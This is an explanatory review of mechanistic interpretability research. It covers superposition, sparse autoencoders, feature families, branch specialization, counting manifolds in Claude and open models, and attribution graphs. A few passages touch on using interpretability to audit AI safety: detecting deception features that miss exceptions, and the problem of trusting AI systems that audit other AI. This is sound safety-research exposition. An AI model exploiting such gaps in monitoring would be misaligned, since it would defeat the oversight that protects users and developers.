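# Understanding whole neural networks through large-scale structure, beyond individual circuits

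## Olah's 2023 hope and the ideas behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how the internal workings of a trained neural network turn its input into its output. Much of this research concerns small pieces of a network, and it is an open question whether understanding such pieces can add up to understanding a whole large model. In May 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, offered a hopeful answer in *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023). He suggested that large networks have an organization above the level of their smallest parts, and that people might use it to understand a model without tracing every connection.

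### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU). Training adjusts the weights. For a given input, the values of all the neurons in a layer form a vector called the layer's activity.

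A feature is a property of the input or output that the network represents, usually as a direction in its neurons' activity. This direction is a particular mixture of neurons, or sometimes just one neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons for curves at particular angles and for dog heads in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a computation. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars from windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom.

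Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed part of this problem to what they called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. For example, InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

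Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in very small networks. The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. Suppose each feature, x₁ and x₂, is either on (1) or off (0). The network can store them as opposite directions, h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

| x₁ | x₂ | stored number h | x₁ read back | x₂ read back |
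|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, because the two features cancel. If each feature is on independently one time in twenty, both are on only one time in 400. Giving the whole number to x₁ and ignoring x₂ would lose x₂ one time in twenty. If each feature is on half the time, the two schemes have the same average squared error. Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept only the two most important ones if the features were often active. With sparse features of equal importance, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

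The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a space with many dimensions has room for far more features. But features that overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others look slightly active too.

Dictionary learning is an attempt to undo the packing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They then trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the layer's activity x as a sum:

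x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature on the current input. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the features, so that few are active at once. The researchers choose how many features to allow. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072, and looked most closely at a set of 4,096, most of which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

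Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and have many layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the layers communicate. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so a feature written by an early layer can directly affect a much later layer. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so we should expect heavy superposition.

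### Too many features

Features help because people can explain them separately. If each of the layer's 512 neurons could only be on or off, the layer would have 2⁵¹² possible states, too many for anyone to inspect. A list of 4,096 features needs 4,096 explanations, which is a lot of work but feasible.

A large model has too many features for a person to inspect one by one. Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted up to 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. At a minute per feature, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to look at them all, before starting on the connections between them. Even dictionaries of this size are incomplete. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah described a set of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods,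 although Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, and therefore that there were at least a hundred times as many features. Practical dictionaries may never capture the rarest ones.

Olah wants to identify all of a model's features, not just those that look important, for the sake of safety. A claim like "this model will never lie" covers everything the model might do, including on inputs that nobody has tried, while ordinary testing measures average behaviour on a sample. If researchers had a complete set of features, they might be able to check such a claim by examining each one. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

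### Why Olah starts from small parts

Olah argues for starting with single neurons and weights, even when the aim is to understand the whole network, because people who search for large structure directly tend to find whatever they expected. For example, a researcher who suspects that an image network contains a dog-head detector would usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activity. The probe will find dog heads, but it will also find them in an earlier layer where the network has computed only snouts, fur and eyes, because those together predict a dog head very accurately. The researcher then credits that layer with a feature the network has not yet computed.

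Someone who has worked out the circuit is in a better position, because their account of it implies what should happen when they edit a particular weight, and the edit can prove the account wrong. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, for a small enough circuit, statements about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. They thought that statements about a whole model might, with enough effort, break down into statements about circuits, which would make circuits an "epistemic foundation" for the field. Olah's 2023 note compares this to programming. Programmers rarely think about the machine instructions their programs reduce to, but they can check those instructions to settle a dispute.

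Olah's position depends heavily on the phrase "with enough effort". In 2021 the detailed accounts covered transformers with one or two attention layers and none of the usual neuron layers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues thought they were still very far from fully reverse-engineering a realistic model. Circuits are of little use for checking claims about large-scale structure if nobody can trace those claims down to them. Olah's position therefore needs intermediate levels, each simple enough to reason with and close enough to the level below to test against it.

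He expects such levels to exist, and takes his picture of them from anatomy. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) likens the study of circuits to the study of tiny veins, while anatomists mostly talk about larger things, such as the heart or the respiratory system. It asks whether a neural network has anything comparable. An organ is a useful idea because a doctor can reason about what a heart does without following each capillary. The comparison cannot show that networks have organs, because evolution and training are different processes, and a network could work well without being organized into distinct parts.

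### The kinds of structure he names

The simplest candidate is the feature family, a group of analogous features that differ along some variable, such as curve detectors for different angles. Olah also points to earlier work at Anthropic that found language-model neurons for "token X in language Y", a family with two variables. A family covering 1,000 words in 20 languages would have 20,000 members, but describing it would take only the two lists, 1,020 entries in all, and a rule for combining them. Olah compares this to a database, which can be easy to understand despite a huge number of entries because it has a structure. The shorter description is useful only if the members work alike, so that what a researcher learns about one holds for the others. Olah thinks this is likely because, in vision networks, the weights that connect families vary in the same regular way as the features do.

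A motif is a small wiring pattern that recurs in many circuits of one network. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, then joins them in neurons that respond to both. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases". They borrowed the idea of motifs from systems biology, where understanding one pattern helps researchers understand every network that contains it. They guessed that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

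Olah reserves the term "structural phenomenon" for large-scale properties of a network. Voss and colleagues list three, including the tendency of related features to gather in the same branch when a network's layers have separate branches. The distinction between structural phenomena and motifs is loose. Equivariance, in which features and their weights rotate together, is a motif in the 2020 essay and a structural phenomenon in the 2021 one. Superposition was also on the 2020 list of motifs, three years before Olah treated it as the main obstacle.

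None of this helps much if researchers must first find the families among millions of unsorted features. Olah hopes the network's weights can be used to find them. If features connect more strongly to related features than to unrelated ones, the weights alone should be enough to sort them, much as one could guess a company's departments from a record of who calls whom. A small experiment by Voss and colleagues found some support for this in the early layers of a vision network without branches. Sorting features this way could also reveal modules, which are parts of a network that do a distinct job largely independently of the rest.

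All of these concern one network at a time. Universality is the recurrence of the same features or circuits in separately trained networks, and it determines how much researchers can learn about other models by studying one. In the strongest case, they could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it on each new model. If universality is mostly false, they will have to start again with each one. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal and noted that circuit research could continue even if it proved false.

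### Induction heads: a small mechanism with a large effect

Olah's best example of a link between the two scales comes from language models. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came before. The induction head uses that record to find the right place to copy from.

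Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the curve of overall error showed a visible bump. The models also got worse at some predictions, as one would expect from induction heads. For example, the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which follows two instances of "Mrs Dursley", became harder to predict.

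Olsson and colleagues ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause the jump or merely appear at the same time. One-layer transformers normally cannot form induction heads and show no jump, but the jump appeared when a small change to the architecture let a single layer form them. The researchers also used ablation, which means removing or suppressing part of a network to see what changes. In small attention-only models, ablating induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there rests mainly on correlation.

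Olah speculates from this case that many circuits each bring their own drop in error, and that some can form only after others. A chart of those dependencies might then explain the course of training and even scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size. A theory of small parts would also show where a large-scale law stops working, as molecular physics does for the ideal gas law when a gas condenses. Induction heads are a favourable example, however. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic, for example, would make only a microscopic change to the same curve.

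### The caveats, and the other route

Olah describes everything in the note as "almost definitionally extremely speculative and uncertain", and asks readers to treat it like ideas from a colleague. Most of his examples of larger structure come from vision models, and he blames superposition for the shortage of examples from language models. Sharing neurons does the least harm when the features involved seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. Features that share neurons therefore tend to have little to do with each other, and their wiring looks scrambled. This explanation is reasonable, but it meant that in 2023 the lack of visible structure in language models could not count as evidence against his hope. The hope became testable only once dictionary learning began to separate features.

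He also considers having other AI systems do the interpreting, as a way to manage without any larger structure. Researchers had recently published a proof of concept, and Olah thinks there is a significant chance that this approach will turn out to be very important, since it could speed up along with AI itself. It would still need a solution to superposition. He dislikes the approach partly as a matter of taste, and compares it to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which no human can take in. His more serious concern is that people who rely on an AI to audit the safety of AI systems need grounds for trusting the auditor. He suspects that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He would therefore like humans to do all the analysis, if at all possible. He accepts that automation may prove necessary, and mentions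 a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and humans still verify the important parts.

In "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, and scalability as perhaps the next. He framed scalability as the question of how researchers who can take a very large model apart into understandable pieces could then understand the model as a whole. Dictionary learning had since brought real progress on taking models apart. He now saw five further hurdles, which he thought researchers could work on in parallel, followed by a final challenge, to "actually understand the neural network". Connections that exist only because features overlap have since become a more important difficulty. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) came to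 regard them as a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to analysing a model's circuits in general.

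## Evidence from comparing features: families, repeated patterns and regions

The first evidence for larger structure came from the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021. Olah and his co-authors, most of them then at OpenAI, worked mainly on InceptionV1, comparing its neurons to look for regularities.

### A family whose weights rotate

InceptionV1 has a family of ten curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation. If one takes an image that activates one detector and slowly rotates it, that detector falls silent and the next one starts to respond. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this symmetry with a standard definition from mathematics:

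f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the image around some point, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activities, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image just shifts the activities along the list. With ten evenly spaced detectors, a turn of 36 degrees would move each detector's activity to its neighbour. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately.

The wiring follows the same symmetry. InceptionV1 applies each detector at every position in the image, so the connection between two features is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and his colleagues studied the connections from early curve detectors to later, more sophisticated ones. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights trace out the curve itself, so the later neuron responds to matching pieces of curve along its length. When they have opposite orientations, the weights are negative.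 If both detectors are turned by 90 degrees, the pattern of weights turns by 90 degrees too. In symbols, W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)), where T rotates both features.

This symmetry shortens the description. Four early detectors and four later ones have 16 grids between them, but only four different angles can separate a pair. Someone who understands those four cases can work out the other twelve by rotation. With ten detectors in each layer, understanding ten cases would be enough to work out all hundred.

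Olah and colleagues chose these detectors because their weights were unusually clean, so other families may be messier. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve neurons by hand, using the algorithm they had read from the network's weights. The artificial neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of curve sizes and orientations. This is good evidence for the account of curve detectors, because neurons built from an account that left out something important would probably have responded differently.

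Other families in InceptionV1 vary by size, by colour, or by both colour and angle. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common than mirror-image pairs. Some families are missing members, and others are looser, such as dog-head detectors for long and short snouts. A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) may explain why such symmetry appears. The paper proves that if a network's overall function has a symmetry, then some choice of weights computes the same function with that symmetry in every layer. The proof assumes that the function largely determines the weights, which mathematicians have established for many, but not all, kinds of network. The theorem also requires the overall function to be symmetric, and an image classifier's function is only roughly so because most photographs are the right way up.

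### A motif and a striped layer

In the dog-head circuit, the earlier example of a motif, the left-facing and right-facing pathways run side by side for three layers before they join. At each step they inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast between left and right. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this, because the network could have detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout regardless of direction. The same joining step appears among colour detectors. Several neurons that respond to green on one side and purple on the other, at different angles, feed a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple. A researcher who understands the step in one circuit can recognize it in the other, although dog heads and colours are unrelated.

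Weight banding is a pattern across a whole layer. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) plotted the weights leading into the last convolutional layer of several image networks. They found horizontal stripes across neurons that were so uniform they first suspected a bug. Many such networks end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image and so discards where it occurred. The researchers think the stripes preserve some information about vertical position before the pooling removes it. The stripes became vertical when they trained a network on images rotated by 90 degrees, and disappeared when they removed the pooling from a simplified network. Removing the pooling also eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19.

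The cause of this large-scale regularity is fairly well understood, unlike the causes of most structures in this field. But the regularity does not help much in understanding what the network has learned about dogs or cars.

### Regions in vision networks

Some networks split their layers into branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. The designers of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, did this to train it on two graphics processors. One branch developed mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. According to *Branch Specialization*, the same division reappears if one retrains AlexNet, splits the early layers of other architectures, or uses a different set of photographs.

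The evidence from InceptionV1 is stronger because it rests on counts of features. In one layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contains all 30 curve-related features. If features fell into branches at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons contains all nine detectors that distinguish black-and-white from colour. Both branches take input from a wider patch of the image than their neighbours do, which might explain why certain features gather in them. But the two layers contain similar features, so patch width would not explain why curve features gather in one layer's wide branch and colour detectors in the other's.

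The small experiment on layers without branches tested whether the division exists anyway. The researchers took the strengths of all the connections between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, ignoring whether each was positive or negative, and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main patterns in a table of numbers. The largest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white neurons, because the two kinds tend to connect to different neurons in the next layer. The second seemed to separate neurons by frequency, meaning how fine a texture they respond to. This suggested that a network with more branches would sort its features by frequency as well as by colour. The researchers trained a network with four branches, and its features were roughly sorted this way.

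The evidence is much less clear in deeper layers. AlexNet's later layers seem to have dozens of small clusters, but the researchers could not be confident that these were more than noise. Olah thinks superposition is probably the cause. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) offers some support for this. After separating overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, Bozoukov found examples of specialization in five of InceptionV1's later layers, with similar features tending to gather in branches of the same type. A count like the one for curves would be more convincing, though, because examples are easier to find than to rule out.

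### Regions in language models

Words have no obvious equivalent of angle or hue. The "token X in language Y" neurons are the best early candidate for a family in a language model, and Olah took them as a sign that such families probably exist "at least in some cases". He describes a pattern in what these neurons respond to. The evidence that curve detectors form a family is stronger because their weights also had a matching pattern.

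Dictionary learning made it possible to compare thousands of language-model features at once. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in the same 256-token stretch. They then used only this record, not the features' directions, to sort the features into groups, or "lobes".

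With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose lobe divided into one for chat and other dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The lobes also occupied different regions of the space of directions. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They grouped the features again, this time by direction alone, and compared the two groupings. The groupings agreed far more than they did after random shuffling, by 954 standard deviations.
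- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. It beat the same classifier trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

Chance cannot explain these figures, but they do not measure how useful the lobes are. Dividing 16,000 features into three regions gives a very coarse map, which mostly reflects the type of document. Features active in the same document may have unrelated functions.

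On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search among the features found mostly noise. They then studied the model's activity on pairs of words with known relations, such as countries and their capitals, and found that irrelevant properties like word length were distorting the parallelograms. Removing these distortions made the parallelograms much clearer. However, this correction relied on relations people already knew, so it is not yet a way to discover new ones. They also had no explanation for why any of this structure forms.

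### Ten features or one curve

Later work has examined the shapes that small groups of features form together. The most detailed example is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum line width. The model receives tokens without their lengths in characters. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit.

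The researchers found ten features that track the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as roughly 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. When the researchers averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150, the 150 points lay along a single twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between them. The ten features, which on their own look like a family similar to the curve detectors, are points spaced along that curve. At any given count, two or three neighbouring features are active, and their strengths together indicate the model's position on the curve.

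A curve is a sensible way to store a count. On a straight line, 150 values would have to be very close together or spread over an enormous range. Giving each value its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through only six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart, and the model can rotate it.

The model uses this rotation to detect when a line is nearly full. The token for the previous line break stores the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads, called boundary heads, compare that width with the current character count. An attention head attends most to the earlier position whose vector, after multiplication by the head's weights, best matches the current one. A boundary head's weights rotate the curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the offset is five, a count of 45 matches a width of 50, a count of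 75 matches a width of 80, and the head attends strongly to the line break whenever about five characters remain. A single head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model sums the outputs of several heads with different offsets to get a precise estimate.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along roughly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not.

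Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the model. Removing the six dimensions in an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break was due. Replacing the stored count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. They also created something like an optical illusion by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. This string marks positions in records of code changes, and some of the heads that count characters also attend to it. The insertion diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

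The same mechanism therefore has two correct descriptions, one with dozens of connected features and the other with a few curves and rotations. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of the first a "complexity tax". This is probably the clearest case so far of what Olah hoped for, a simpler, higher-level account that still agrees with the individual features. But the researchers could not have started from the curve. They first tried to work without features and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. It also helped that a character count is easy to vary from 1 to 150, since nobody knows how to order examples of a concept like irony in the same way.

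It is also unclear how common such curves are. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in how three open models represent bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves for quantities the model could work out locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. This is a little surprising, because counting characters also requires adding up over many positions.

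### Feature splitting

The number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 is a fact about the network, because neurons are part of it, but the number of features in a dictionary depends on the size researchers choose. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features in place of a broad one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" might split into one for lowercase "s" and one for capital "S".

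This makes it hard to know what a feature family is. A set of similar features might be separate things that the model treats alike, or one thing that the dictionary has split. The line-breaking study has examples of both. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in nearly the same places, so those ten features don't depend on one particular training run. Yet three features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at any line width, another preferred wide lines, and the last preferred positions close to the end of the line. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a worse result for curved shapes in general, which dictionaries in practice scatter over many local features that partly duplicate each other.

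A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to spot. A feature for words starting with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature responds to it instead. *looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the safety risk that a feature that seems to detect deception might only detect "deceptive behavior, except not deception on Monday". Anyone relying on that feature would miss the exception and might not think to look for it.

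One proposed remedy is the hierarchical, or Matryoshka, dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. During training, the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the model's activity by itself, as does a larger part that includes the first, and so on. This favors general features early in the dictionary and more detailed ones later. It should help most where concepts nest, as "poodle" does within "dog". A counting curve has no broad and narrow members, so a hierarchy would not recover it.

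There may be no single correct list of features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask how well it matches the set of examples that activate a feature. In their framework, splitting and absorption are different ways these sets can overlap. One concept can correspond to many features and one feature to many concepts, and the feature that best matches a concept may be better described by another concept.

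### Do the same features appear in other models?

For vision, *Zoom In* offered anecdotal evidence that included curve detectors from four architectures. The counting curve allows a more careful test in language models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and gave them to several families of open models. At each layer, it tested how well a linear formula could recover the character count from the model's activity. An R² of 1 would mean the formula recovered the count perfectly.

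| Model | Best layer | R² at that layer | Variation captured by three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

Every model except GPT-2 had a smooth curve ordered by position. In Llama and Gemma, where the researchers also examined dictionaries, many features responded to a limited range of positions, as in Claude. GPT-2 was also poor at the task. Its largest version put line breaks in the right place 20% of the time, compared with 64% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, which suggests that training data matters more here than size.

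This is decent evidence that separately trained models arrive at similar representations of the same quantity. But the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude, and the curve turned clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others. T-Tech tested only whether the information is present, not whether the models use it through anything like boundary heads. A catalogue of universal features would need many more cases, preferably including some less mechanical than counting characters.

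### Similar features with different jobs

Features that seem to be about the same topic can have opposite effects, so sorting them by topic is a poor guide to what they do. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features in Claude that seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them did not make the differences obvious. Some are active when the next word is too long for the line and make a line break more likely, while others are active when the word will only just fit and make a line break less likely.

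Features with unrelated meanings can also work together. In one of their examples, the next word was "aluminum", and the feature that predicted a line break had two main inputs: a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for being near the end of a line. Comparing the meanings of these two inputs would not suggest that they work together. The researchers learned that by tracing the connections.

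## Evidence from tracing connections between features

In InceptionV1, researchers could read circuits from the weights between neurons. Neurons in a language model have too many meanings for this to work, so in March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace connections between features instead. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

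### From Dallas to Austin

The method begins with a replacement model, a more interpretable model that imitates the original. Its main part is a transcoder, which replaces a layer's neurons with features and predicts the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

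The imitation reconstructs the neurons' output with an error of about 22%. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Each earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a connection weight. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the prompt to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least influential ones, and researchers group similar features by hand.

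One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph showed an intermediate step, which Claude would not need if it had memorized the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together promoted "Austin".

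Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. The swap suggests that Claude gets from state to capital in a similar way for different states, so researchers might not have to study each state separately.

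Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are all successes. Patterns that recur in the published graphs may therefore be less common in the model as a whole.

### Patterns that recur across prompts

Most of the graphs begin with features for particular tokens, pass through more abstract features, and end with features that promote particular words. A separate measurement supports this observation. Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs and their translations through Claude and compared the active features. A paragraph and its translations shared more features in the middle layers than near the beginning or end, and more in Claude than in a smaller model.

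The language-independent features passed a more direct test. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that they could change three parts of the computation separately:

- **The operation:** replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made Claude give a synonym in the right language.
- **The word:** replacing features for "small" with features for "hot" made Claude give the opposite of "hot".
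- **The language:** replacing the features that track the language made Claude give the same answer in another language.

The new features for the operation and the word came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This resembles the "token X in language Y" family, but the evidence is stronger because the interventions show that the parts can be recombined. The separation is imperfect, since changing the operation required six times the features' normal strength and English seems to be the default output language.

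Some circuits are active unless other features suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replies that it has no record of him. Features active in any conversation with a user activate "can't answer" features. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes made Claude express uncertainty. However, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

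The same circuit helps explain why Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, probably because Claude recognized his name, and strongly suppressing them eventually made Claude decline to answer.

Another frequent pattern is the coherent feedforward loop, which biologists also find in living organisms. In this pattern, one feature promotes another both directly and through an intermediate feature. For example, the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly and through the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues observed this pattern but did not test it as a general rule. It is weaker evidence of learned organization than the other patterns because every layer of a transformer can use the output of any earlier layer, which makes direct connections easy to form. A cross-layer transcoder also makes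 these connections more prominent.

### Does the replacement model take the same steps?

Some of these direct connections may exist only in the replacement model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in February 2026, demonstrates this with a small hand-built network that determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The network's first layer makes the two comparisons, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each recognized one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting circuit wrongly suggests that the network computes the answer in one step.

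The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It is meant to keep few features active, but it increases only slowly as one feature writes to more layers, because it depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, so a single feature that writes all four incurs a penalty of about 2, while four separate features would incur about 4.

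There is some evidence of the same problem in real language models. In Gemma-2-2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to features in the first two layers, while graphs from ordinary transcoders, each trained for one layer, spread it evenly across layers. The graphs also differed on how the model completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer version suggested pure memorization, but the ordinary version included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This favours the ordinary version, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't know the model's true circuit.

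In the comments, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two different procedures can give the same answers everywhere, and that the tool is meant to show which one the model uses. Another reader had tried something close to the researchers' preferred remedy, a separate penalty for each output vector, on the open model Qwen 3. This barely changed how active features were spread across the layers. Ameisen and colleagues had themselves warned in 2025 that cross-layer graphs can hide steps.

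This bias removes steps rather than inventing them. The Texas step appeared despite it and passed an intervention test, so it is probably real. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, also reported it in Gemma-2-2B. But a graph with no intermediate step is poor evidence that the model answered without one.

### Addition and the fixed wiring

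An attribution graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how it adds any two numbers. A general account needs connections that stay the same whatever the prompt. For two features, this fixed connection is the virtual weight:

V = (d₁ + d₂ + …) · e

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the vectors the earlier feature adds to the residual stream before the later feature reads it, and e is the later feature's input vector. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It is zero if the vectors are perpendicular. On any prompt, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later feature at the same token position is V times the earlier feature's current strength.

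Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these weights for addition. To compute 36 + 59, Claude uses several paths at once. One works out the last digit, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to promote sums ending in 5. Others estimate that the answer is around 92. Combining the last digit with the estimate gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The paths therefore work fairly independently, like small modules.

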